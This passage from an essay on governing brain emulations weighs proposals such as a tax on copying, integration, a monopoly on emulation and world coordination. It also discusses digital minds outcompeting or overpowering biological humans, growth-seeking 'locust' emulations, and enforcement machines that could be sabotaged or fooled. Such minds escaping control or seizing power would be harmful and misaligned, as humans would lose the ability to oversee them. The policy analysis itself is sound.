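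Bostrom's tax is meant to change which minds succeed, whereas a flat tax on every copy would compensate biological people without making humanlike emulations any more competitive. Hanson accepts the second way of being outcompeted, which Bostrom sees as a disaster. He tells people who don't want to become heavily copied uploads to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

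He also warns against delay, because computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban. The first emulations afterwards could then run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, which would give them a bigger advantage over later ones. A more sudden transition would also carry a greater risk of war and unrest. This is a good argument against waiting for its own sake, but a weaker one against a delay that governments used to agree on a tax or to choose carefully whom to scan.

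Hanson also thinks people should not segregate emulations. He argues that short people don't rise up and kill the tall because some of their best friends are tall, and because blond people might be next. Violence is more common between neighbouring nations or sharply separated classes. He would therefore let emulations live, work and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else. He thinks it would be especially unwise to treat them as property, tax them unusually heavily or banish them to space.

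Integration might reduce the risk of theft that worries Bostrom, but it wouldn't slow the growth of efficient minds. It would also be hard to achieve across large differences in speed, because an emulation that waits hours for every reply may form few friendships with biological humans.

### A monopoly on emulation

Under a stricter proposal, governments would regulate emulation heavily, or a single organisation would own the technology. Otherwise, someone could make random changes to many copies of a brain, keep the cleverest copies and repeat, without understanding why the changes worked. The copies might quickly become more intelligent while their values drifted.

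Experimenters could reduce value drift by leaving long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that each improved generation had time to work out how to preserve its values. Or they could stop early and ask the slightly improved minds to find a safer method. But a careful experimenter would lose to a competitor who skipped these precautions, which is the reason for having only one experimenter.

Another reason for control is the kind of people who would volunteer. Destructive scanning would attract people who tolerate risk. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone willing to test such changes on their own copies would have to be fairly untroubled by creating damaged ones. A monopoly could choose more cautious people.

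A monopoly on emulation would leave nobody to correct the owner's mistakes or resist the owner's ambitions. Anyone who fears malice more than accidents has reason to prefer several owners. A monopoly also wouldn't prevent competition from learned AI. Laboratories in several countries already share the methods for mapping brains, so governments would have to agree on who held the monopoly. The proposal therefore depends on much the same cooperation as Bostrom's tax.

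### How likely protection is

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats digital minds as one example of a wider problem, which is that competition can take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. For example, early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win territory, and eventually nearly everyone farmed.

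Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If competition would inevitably decide the future without any of them, then

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who thought each condition as likely as not would get a minimum of 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition a chance of almost 80 per cent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

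The prospects for coordination are mixed. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, and a fisher could see if another boat was in his spot. Limits on copying emulations might be harder to enforce, as Hanson notes that people might use cryptography to hide forbidden copies.

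Shulman's inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side, might help uncover them. Assadi also discusses treaties under which countries deposit money they lose if they cheat, and machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. Such machines might be open to sabotage. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but could be fooled. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

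A strong defence might protect humanlike minds from extinction without stopping their share of the population from shrinking. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life before ships could reach them, while farmers came to make up nearly all of humanity.

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes between emulations that compete only because others do and emulations that value growth for its own sake. The first kind would all rather take their evenings off, but would fall behind unless the others did too, so they have good reason to sign a treaty. The second kind, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", have no such reason, and the only ways to deal with them are to stop them from arising or to keep them from growing too powerful.

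A commenter on the talk guessed that defence was 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, and so thought that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, despite the dangers.

### Stagnation and tyranny

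Assadi thinks competition could plausibly destroy most of humanity's potential permanently, a danger known as *value erosion*. The best possible future may be vastly better than a merely good one, and competition does not always favor what is good.

Trying to prevent value erosion may be futile, however. If people worry about it because they think competition shapes history more than decisions do, they should also doubt that their own decisions can stop it. Assadi's partial answer is that for most of history nobody had the technology to coordinate the whole world, so past failures may be weak evidence of what will be possible later.

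It may also be dangerous, according to an argument by Caplan, cited by Assadi, that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. No free country would exist to show its rulers that people could live better, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help the rulers stay in power, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime".

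Emulation could strengthen such a state, whether the state protects humanlike minds or enforces a dictator's wishes. Forethought explains that preserved minds could help ensure that people make future decisions democratically, or that the world always does what one particular group would have wanted.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disrupted anyone's life. It could allow novelty and experiment because it would keep the power to intervene if something went wrong. Yet he concedes that creating one might increase the risk of permanent global oppression. Intervening later would depend on noticing the danger in time, which could be hard because a dangerous type of emulation might stay rare for years. A government that watched minds closely enough to notice it would have enough surveillance to support a tyranny.

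Unregulated competition doesn't guarantee freedom or variety, though. Assadi notes that if technology stops advancing, the practices that are winning at that point could dominate indefinitely. A ruler could also build Shulman's army of loyal copies without a world government.

A tax on computing hardware would require less surveillance than a tax on outsourcing, which officials could enforce only by looking inside every mind. Hardware is easier to find because large data centres need buildings and power, and the proceeds could go to emulations that volunteered for inspection. If wealth consisted mainly of hardware, whole minds would get back what they had paid, so in the earlier model a 1 per cent tax on everyone would produce the same shares as a 1 per cent tax on outsourcers alone. The major powers would still have to agree to the tax, and somebody would have to decide which applicants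 were humanlike. An inspector could abuse that power by withholding the subsidy, which would be a serious threat to an emulation that couldn't pay for its hardware without it.
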